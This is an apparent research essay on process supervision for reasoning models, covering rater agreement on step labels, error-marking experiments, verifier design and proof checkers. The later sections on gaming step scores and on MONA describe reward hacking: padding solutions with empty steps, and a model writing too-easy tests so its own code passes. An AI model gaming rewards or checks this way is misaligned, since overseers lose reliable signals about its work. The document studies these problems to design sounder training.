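Rewarding the chances of success favours the solution that fails, because it looked promising for longer. If the developer instead rewards the changes in those chances, the intermediate values cancel and the total reward depends only on the result, as it did with the toxicity rewards.

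Such labels save rater time but use more computing. They also have Emadi's problem. If a model succeeds once in 38,000 attempts from an early step, a developer can expect to need at least that many completions to see one success, and having a person read and judge the step becomes worthwhile again.

A model trained to collect as many good steps as possible may learn to write solutions that are almost entirely right but still useless, wherever the step rewards come from. For example, if each of a hundred steps is right 99% of the time, the expected number of right steps is 99, but all hundred are right only 37% of the time. Emadi examined fifty solutions to grade-school problems and found that 16% had a step score of at least 0.8 but a wrong final answer.

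Rewarding only flawless solutions would correct the training objective but weaken the training signal. For a hundred-step solution with 95% accuracy per step, the signal for improving the steps is only about 0.6% as strong as when the model earns a point for each correct step. Emadi proposes starting with points for each correct step and gradually shifting the weight to flawless solutions as the model improves.

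### Another look at the two span experiments

The best-known evidence for training on human-marked errors comes from the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues and the rewriting experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues. Both groups reported better models than training on ordinary preferences produced, but neither isolated the effect of marking spans.

In the question-answering experiment, the narrow win on overall quality is weak evidence, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. The gain in completeness is more convincing, because the model trained on marked errors won 39 times and lost 19, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

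However, the completeness reward applied to the whole answer, and its reward model was trained on 6,821 pairs based on raters' corrections, fewer than half as many as the preference model had. The advantage over preferences in this comparison therefore seems to come from asking about one quality at a time, or from the corrections, rather than from locating errors. The model trained on marked errors also made fewer errors of fact and relevance, and locating the errors may have contributed to that. Researchers could test this by keeping all three reward models but giving their rewards together at the end of each answer.

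The toxicity experiment comes closer to isolating the timing of rewards, but its two versions also differed in the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, which was 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. Wu and colleagues chose these weights to make the two versions similarly fluent. They report that a higher weight leaves more toxicity, so the heavier penalty may explain some of the difference in toxicity. But the model with sentence rewards was also more fluent despite its lighter penalty, which is hard to explain unless the sentence rewards were better.

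In the rewriting experiment, the preference-trained model skipped the imitation stage. That stage achieved nothing by itself, but it may have made the other models' later training more effective. The rewrites also changed more than the annotators had complained about, because the rewriting model was instructed to fix any formatting errors at each step and could edit beyond the marked span. Judges may partly have rewarded tidier lists that no annotator had asked for.

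The human evaluation was also small. Its 263 comparisons covered seven models, or twenty-one possible pairs, so if they were spread evenly, only about a dozen compared the best model directly with the preference-trained one. The gap was larger under the automatic judge, so chance probably does not explain the whole result, but the annotators may still have contributed little to it. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that a model could supply the complaints too, but they did not try it.

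Both experiments used small models, and CH-Wang and colleagues write that nobody knows whether their method would improve leading models. A stronger model might need less help finding its mistakes, or it might make mistakes that only a careful reader could catch.

### Marked words against one number

A translation experiment provides the comparison that both of those studies lack. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten students, eight of them studying translation or interpreting, to check German translations of TED talks. In some sentences they marked the words that were wrong, and in others they corrected the translation. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

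The researchers then trained the translation system further on about 1,040 sentences of each kind. For the marked sentences, training made unmarked words more likely and marked words less likely. They also replaced each sentence's marks with a single weight, based on the share of words marked, and applied it to every word. They did the same with the corrections. The score below, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

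| Training signal | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (original system) | 23.9 |
| Random marks | 24.1 |
| Corrections, one fifth of the sentences | 24.1 |
| One number per sentence, from marks | 24.5 |
| One number per sentence, from corrections | 24.6 |
| Marked words | 24.6 |
| All corrections | 24.6 |

The system trained on marks did as well as the one trained on corrections, though the marks took students a fifth of the time. It did better than a system trained on only as many corrections as students could make in that time. The researchers describe the saving as "several orders of magnitude" in their conclusion, but they measured a fivefold saving. Three bilingual raters also found little difference between marks and corrections. They judged 64% of translations from the system trained on marks to be at least as good as the original system's, compared with 65% for the system trained on corrections.

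The marks contained useful information, since random marks helped much less. But nearly all of the gain remained when the researchers discarded the marks' locations and kept only how bad each sentence was. Location may matter little here because a sentence is short. If a developer penalises a whole sentence for one wrong word, the penalty also falls on a few good words, but if they penalise a whole essay for one false sentence, it falls on hundreds.

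The experiment removed the errors' locations from the training data, but the students still had to find the errors. If they had scored each sentence at a glance, their scores might have been worse. Kocmi and colleagues found something similar with translation raters, whose overall scores were more accurate than scores calculated by formula from the errors they had just marked. Marking errors may help mainly by making raters read carefully. If so, a developer could ask for highlights and train on the overall score.

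Low agreement between raters did not prevent learning either. Even on the share of wrong words, the students' agreement was only 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections (Krippendorff's alpha), yet both kinds of feedback improved the system by the same amount. Students left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting, and their corrections often rewrote translations that were already adequate. Raters may agree more when using a particular method simply because it encourages them all to change too much.

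### Criteria that leave something out

More detailed feedback can also make a reward model worse. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 computer-generated images that people had rated from 1 to 4 for how well each satisfied a request. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted more specific attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, photorealistic or funny, and whether it showed the requested objects and actions. They then predicted the same rating from a weighted sum of these attribute predictions.

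The direct model matched people's ratings of new images better than the detailed models did, even when they were trained on the same number of images. If each attribute label cost as much as an overall rating, the labels for the detailed models would also cost several times as much. Adding attributes about the request to those about image quality improved the detailed models, but they still matched people's ratings less well than the direct model.

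This result is weaker evidence against human feedback than it may seem, because an AI system, rather than people, scored the attributes, and its errors passed into the reward model. The labels also described whole images, so the experiment tests the use of separate criteria, not the marking of faulty regions.

The design of the detailed models probably also hurt their performance. They score an image using only a weighted sum of listed attributes. If viewers dislike an awkward crop and no attribute covers it, the sum can't account for it, while the direct model can learn it from the ratings. A weighted sum also can't represent a preference for bright images that applies only when they aren't chaotic.

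In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues created an artificial preference from attributes they chose themselves, so they knew the list of attributes was complete. This time, detailed feedback helped. A developer who knows what people care about can therefore gain from asking about each attribute separately. If the developer is still guessing, it would be safer to collect overall judgments as well and train the reward model directly on both.

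## What the rating evidence implies for process supervision

Process supervision works only if somebody can tell which steps are wrong. People identify wrong steps almost perfectly when the reasoning is mechanical, such as sorting a list of words. On factual questions, and in surgery and law, their agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Software can increasingly check the mechanical steps, so developers mostly need people for the steps on which people agree least.

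### Agreement from word puzzles to surgery

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset built from a language model's attempts at simple puzzles. For four kinds of puzzle, at least three people without special expertise looked for the first mistake in each attempt. In one attempt, the model was sorting four words and left one out halfway through, a mistake people are unlikely to disagree about.

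Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, used questions that require both facts and logic, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Five annotators judged whether each step followed from the ones before it, and in a separate task, five judged whether Wikipedia supported the facts. The researchers separated the tasks because they thought the two ways of thinking interfered with each other. If a model overstates the population of Texas and concludes that Texas has more people than California, the conclusion still counts as logically correct.

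For the dataset FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues had experts check every sentence of 452 arguments that language models had written about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar.

| Reasoning | Labellers per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of simple puzzle | At least 3 non-experts | 0.979 to 0.998 |
| Lojban grammar | 2 experts | 0.658 |
| Surgery | 2 doctors | 0.577 |
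| Law | 3 attorneys | 0.518 |
| General questions, factual steps | 5 annotators | 0.49 |
| General questions, logical steps | 5 annotators | 0.46 |

Some of the figures are kappa and others are Krippendorff's alpha, and the puzzle labellers marked only the first mistake, so small differences between rows mean little. But the gap between the first row and the rest is too large to come from these differences in method.

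Formal rules do not guarantee agreement either. The second Lojban expert objected to 18 of the 48 questions, saying that neither answer was grammatical. The first expert replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the relevant rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

The more steps an answer has, the more likely annotators are to disagree on at least one of them. In the study by Jacovi and colleagues, 18% of answers had at least one step on which no three of the five annotators chose the same label. The answers averaged about 3.4 steps. If every step independently had the same chance of such a split, that chance was about 6%, and a twenty-step answer would have about a 69% chance of at least one split.

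People may also disagree because they reason differently. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators judged reasoning for relevance, mathematical accuracy, consistency and overall correctness. Their agreement varied widely, and the researchers suspected that differences in reasoning style were responsible.

The puzzles are also the tasks where developers now least need people to find mistakes. In 2023, the best model that Tyen and colleagues tested, GPT-4, found the first mistake only 53% of the time. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the test with newer models that reason at length before answering, and these models did far better.

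### Harder problems need labels more and get worse ones

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first mistake in solutions by twelve open models. Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers brought in a fourth and then a fifth, and discarded the solution unless three experts gave the same answer. The last two columns show how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions the researchers kept.

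| Problems | Right answers with a faulty step | Agreed, sound solutions | Agreed, faulty solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 3.5% | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| School competitions (MATH) | 18.8% | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 32.2% | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 51.8% | 80.1% | 47.8% |

The first column supports process supervision. On the hardest set, if a program had checked only final answers, more than half of the solutions it approved would have contained a faulty argument. But as the need for step labels grows, the experts agree less about where the fault is.

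The table also overstates how often the experts agreed, because it leaves out the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded. Counting those, the first three experts all agreed on only about 46%. If each expert had a 77% chance of finding the right step in any solution, and wrong choices never coincided, three experts would also agree 46% of the time. But panels of up to five would then fail to settle only about 8% of solutions, far fewer than 30%. The disagreement was probably concentrated in particular solutions, and a few more votes would not have settled many of them.

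These experts even had reference solutions to consult. Zheng and colleagues supplied them after the experts reported that they hesitated over problems they did not know how to solve, which slowed their labeling and made it worse.

*LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar test in science and logic, discarded only about 15% of its labels. It used different problems and a different method, in which annotators who disagreed saw each other's labels and reasons. This method resembles adjusted-rater scoring in American essay examinations and has the same weakness, which is that a persuasive annotator may win the others over.

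The most difficult material takes far longer to label. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, hired mathematicians to label solutions by leading models to problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Labelling and three rounds of review took more than 500 hours for 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. That is about 16 minutes per step, or two and a half hours per solution. At the same pace, a dataset as large as PRM800K, with 75,000 solutions, would occupy more than ninety people for a year. (PRM800K itself was much cheaper per solution, because its problems were easier and its labellers stopped at the first mistake.)

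Assessing answers is also slow in medicine. The clinicians who assessed a model's answers to difficult exam questions for Recchia and colleagues reported a median of 29 minutes per question.

### Right conclusions with wrong reasons

Step labels are supposed to help most when bad reasoning leads to a correct answer, but the raters in the study by Uesato and colleagues agreed poorly about such solutions. The programming part of FindTheFlaws provides similar evidence.

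Two programmers judged whether a piece of code solved a problem, and they agreed 96.6% of the time. They then looked for faults in explanations of why the code did or did not work. When an explanation's verdict was wrong, their descriptions of the fault matched in 59.6% of cases. When the verdict was right but the reasons were faulty, their descriptions matched in only 26.4% of cases, and usually only one of the two had noticed a fault.

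The percentages are approximate because a language model decided whether two descriptions matched. The result still suggests that people rely on a wrong answer to alert them to bad reasoning. A developer who wants labels for solutions with right answers will probably need more labellers per solution, and a fault that only one of them reports may still be real.

### Where an error shows and where it began

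Even careful labellers can mark the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ten-year-old boy who recently developed diabetes and needs daily insulin. The model has to explain what damaged his insulin-producing cells. In the second step, it commits to a cause without support. The next two steps correctly describe genes and immune cells involved in type 1 diabetes. The fifth step refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is plainly wrong because furosemide is a drug.

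A checker that read forwards and stopped at the first obvious mistake marked the fifth step as the error. Training on that label would treat the unsupported claim in the second step as correct and penalise only the obvious mistake it led to.

The proposed remedy is a system that checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it can support the next step. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, the system examines that part of the reasoning more closely. It lists steps where the error might have started, rewrites each one, and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

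People reading forwards accept a plausible step before its consequences make them suspicious. Reading forwards would be enough if they checked perfectly, because true premises and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion. The problem seems to grow with length. In a structured addition task, a method that only read forwards scored 99.4 on the shortest problems and 46.6 on the longest, while the new method scored 98.4 and 56.5.

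However, a checker that returns to earlier steps to look for the cause of an error will sometimes flag a step that has nothing wrong with it. On medical reasoning, with one of the models Wang and colleagues tested, their method found the first error in 38% of faulty solutions, compared with 29% for forward checking, but it also approved fewer sound solutions (72%, compared with 80%).

These checkers were all language models, but human labellers who stop at the first mistake may have the same problem. A developer could test this by planting errors at known steps, then having one group of labellers stop at the first mistake they see and another read to the end before choosing. If the second group finds more of the planted errors without rejecting more sound steps, the extra reading is worth paying for.

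### Knowing that the answer is wrong

A wrong final answer might create a halo effect and lead labellers to find fault with sound steps. This is an inference from essay research, and no study of step labels appears to have tested it.

The question matters for PRM800K because, according to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, labellers saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution. The researchers thought the answer would help labellers clear up their own misunderstandings, whereas a full solution might bias them towards one approach. In the main phase of labelling, only 13% of solutions reached the correct answer, so labellers could usually tell that the solution contained a mistake.

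Even a small bias would matter, because labelling stopped at the first rejected step. Suppose the real mistake is in the seventh step, and knowing that the answer is wrong gives a labeller a 5% chance of rejecting each of the six sound steps before it. The labeller would then stop before reaching the real mistake about 26% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues have some evidence on raters' expectations, although it concerns whole answers. Partway through the medical work, they told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician then agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The other nine clinicians hardly changed as a group. The warning may have made one person more accurate, but the questions before and after it were different, and the researchers did not design this as an experiment.

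A direct test would use solutions that are sound up to a known step and show the correct final answer to only half the labellers. If those who see the answer reject more of the sound steps, the answer is biasing them. If they also find more real mistakes, the developer would have to weigh that benefit against the bias. The experts' hesitation in *ProcessBench* suggests that hiding all reference material would make labelling worse on hard problems.

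### Labels that carry over

The marks an essay rater gives can also influence one another, so a labeller who has just approved ten steps may read the eleventh less critically. This too is an inference, and the effect could be small, since changing the order of criteria made little difference to the raters in Kim's experiment.

The usual remedies for essays are hard to apply to reasoning. An examiner can mark the criteria in random order or give each to a different rater, but a labeller cannot judge a step without knowing what came before. Mukherjee and colleagues' method for language models links each step to the earlier steps it depends on. A developer could use it to show labellers the steps in random order, each with only the earlier steps it depends on, and compare the results with labels given in sequence. A simpler test would put the same faulty step after two sound steps for some labellers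 and after fifteen for others. If earlier labels influence later ones, the second group should miss the fault more often.

Having different people judge facts and logic may also help. Jacovi and colleagues allowed this, so one person's doubts about a fact need not influence another's verdict on the logic. They did not compare it with having the same people do both tasks, so its effect is unknown.

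### Sound steps and a poor argument

Wiseman objected to adding up marks for the parts of an essay, which suggests by analogy that a solution can be a poor argument even if each of its steps is acceptable.

In the early work on PRM800K, labellers chose among several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. If no step made progress, the solution could continue from one that was merely correct. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made "frustratingly slow progress". The researchers later switched to complete solutions written in advance.

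Omissions are harder to label because there is no missing step to mark. In one solution in *Hard2Verify*, the model divided a proof into cases and left one out. The mathematicians marked the step that introduced the cases as incomplete, because their instructions required every claim to have enough support. Good instructions can therefore let annotators assign some faults of the whole solution to a specific step.

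A developer could find out how much the step labels still miss by asking some experts to label the steps and others to grade the whole argument. If the grades predict a separate panel's judgment better than the step labels do, the developer should collect both, the equivalent of giving an essay an overall mark alongside analytic ones.

### What developers did with step rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave three reasons for deciding against step rewards in its January 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labels do not scale. Third, a model trained against a learned step reward model will exploit its flaws, and retraining the reward model to prevent this complicates training. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on fixed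 rules that checked final answers.

The evidence on raters supports the second reason, at least for hard problems. Pandit and colleagues also report that earlier attempts to train with step rewards had improved only slightly on outcome rewards. They blame the automatic labels, which measure whether a step could lead to the right answer rather than whether the step itself is correct.

Tests of error-finding agree with these findings. Zheng and colleagues found that a reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels outperformed several trained on estimated labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a model trained on automatic substitutes for step labels was very poor at locating mistakes, and that the best result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step supervision. Zhang and colleagues had trained that model on step labels for which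 two automatic methods agreed, so it did not depend on human labelers. Step supervision still seems to help, but it does not have to come from people.

Developers have also moved towards verifiers that write a critique before giving a verdict. In November 2025 DeepSeek described one for DeepSeekMath-V2. The verifier reads an entire proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model checks whether the listed problems are real. This design combines both sides of the old essay debate, since the verifier has to locate the faults but the reward is a judgment of the whole proof.

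The results in *Hard2Verify* suggest why looking for specific faults helps. GPT-5 scored 69.7 out of 100 when asked only for the first mistake, and 75.7 when asked to label every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8. However, some weaker models scored lower when labeling every step, and the weakest approved almost every step.

A small open model scored about 60 at labelling steps when it reasoned briefly and 71 when it reasoned at length. A majority vote of up to sixteen brief attempts brought no real improvement. Roy Cox would have expected this, since sixteen attempts by one model are more like one examiner marking an essay sixteen times than sixteen examiners marking it once. Several people might do better together. Still, developers should be cautious about applying Wiseman's advice to step labels, because nobody can check a proof without sustained attention.

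### Gaming the step scores

Suppose a solution has four steps and one is wrong. A reward that averages the step labels gives it 0.75. If the model adds six true but empty remarks, the average rises to 0.9, although the argument is no better. A reward that sums the labels rises from 3 to 9.

Multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest removes the benefit of padding, but it gives the model an incentive to put a doubtful inference inside a long step whose other claims are sound, or to leave it unstated. Developers therefore need to control what counts as a step, which was DeepSeek's first difficulty.

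Rewarding individual steps also differs from rewarding valid arguments, as Emadi showed in theory. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. The mathematicians had counted any step that depended on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a more lenient rule would have marked even more of its steps correct.

Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can also make that reasoning a less faithful account of how it reached its answer.

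### Approval one step at a time

*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses a different kind of gaming, in which a model takes an early action because it makes a later reward easier to get. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training gives each action credit only for its own reward, but the overseer who sets that reward considers the action's likely later effects.

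In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the tests when the code later passed them, so the model learned to write tests that were too easy. MONA instead rewarded the tests based on a judgment of the tests themselves, and the model did not learn to make them too easy.

The drawback of MONA is that the model does not learn good plans that the overseer cannot recognise, because it never receives credit for a surprising action that turns out well.

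The agreement studies show another limit. If overseers approve plausible but unsupported claims, as readers of the diabetes example might, training will encourage such claims and will not correct them when they lead to failures later. This suggests that MONA should work best where overseers judge single steps well. A developer could test the overseers beforehand by planting faulty steps and measuring how many they approve.

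### Proof checkers and the work left for people

A proof checker such as Lean removes the need for human step labels in formalised mathematics. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and established results. Its verdict is therefore unaffected by the halo effects, fatigue and confident tone that can bias human raters.

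In 2025 Pandit and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution would need rigorous checking at every step. By late 2026, AI companies were releasing some of their major proofs with versions for the proof checker Lean, so reviewers could rely on it to check each step.

People still have to decide whether the formal theorem means what they intended, since Lean accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. When a proof fails, the error Lean reports may also come some steps after the poor decision that caused it. Lean doesn't assess whether a proof is clear or interesting.

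No such checker exists for a diagnosis or a legal argument, so human labels matter most in fields like these, where experts agree only moderately and their time is expensive. The surgical data in FindTheFlaws suggest a partial remedy. Two doctors independently labelled 204 sentences and agreed on 168. When three other clinicians judged those 168 sentences, their majority verdict matched the label 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.764, compared with 0.583 between the two original doctors. Labelling every step twice and keeping only the labels that match would give a developer fairly dependable training data at twice the cost. But it would also remove 18% of the sentences, including many of the doubtful claims on which a model most needs guidance.
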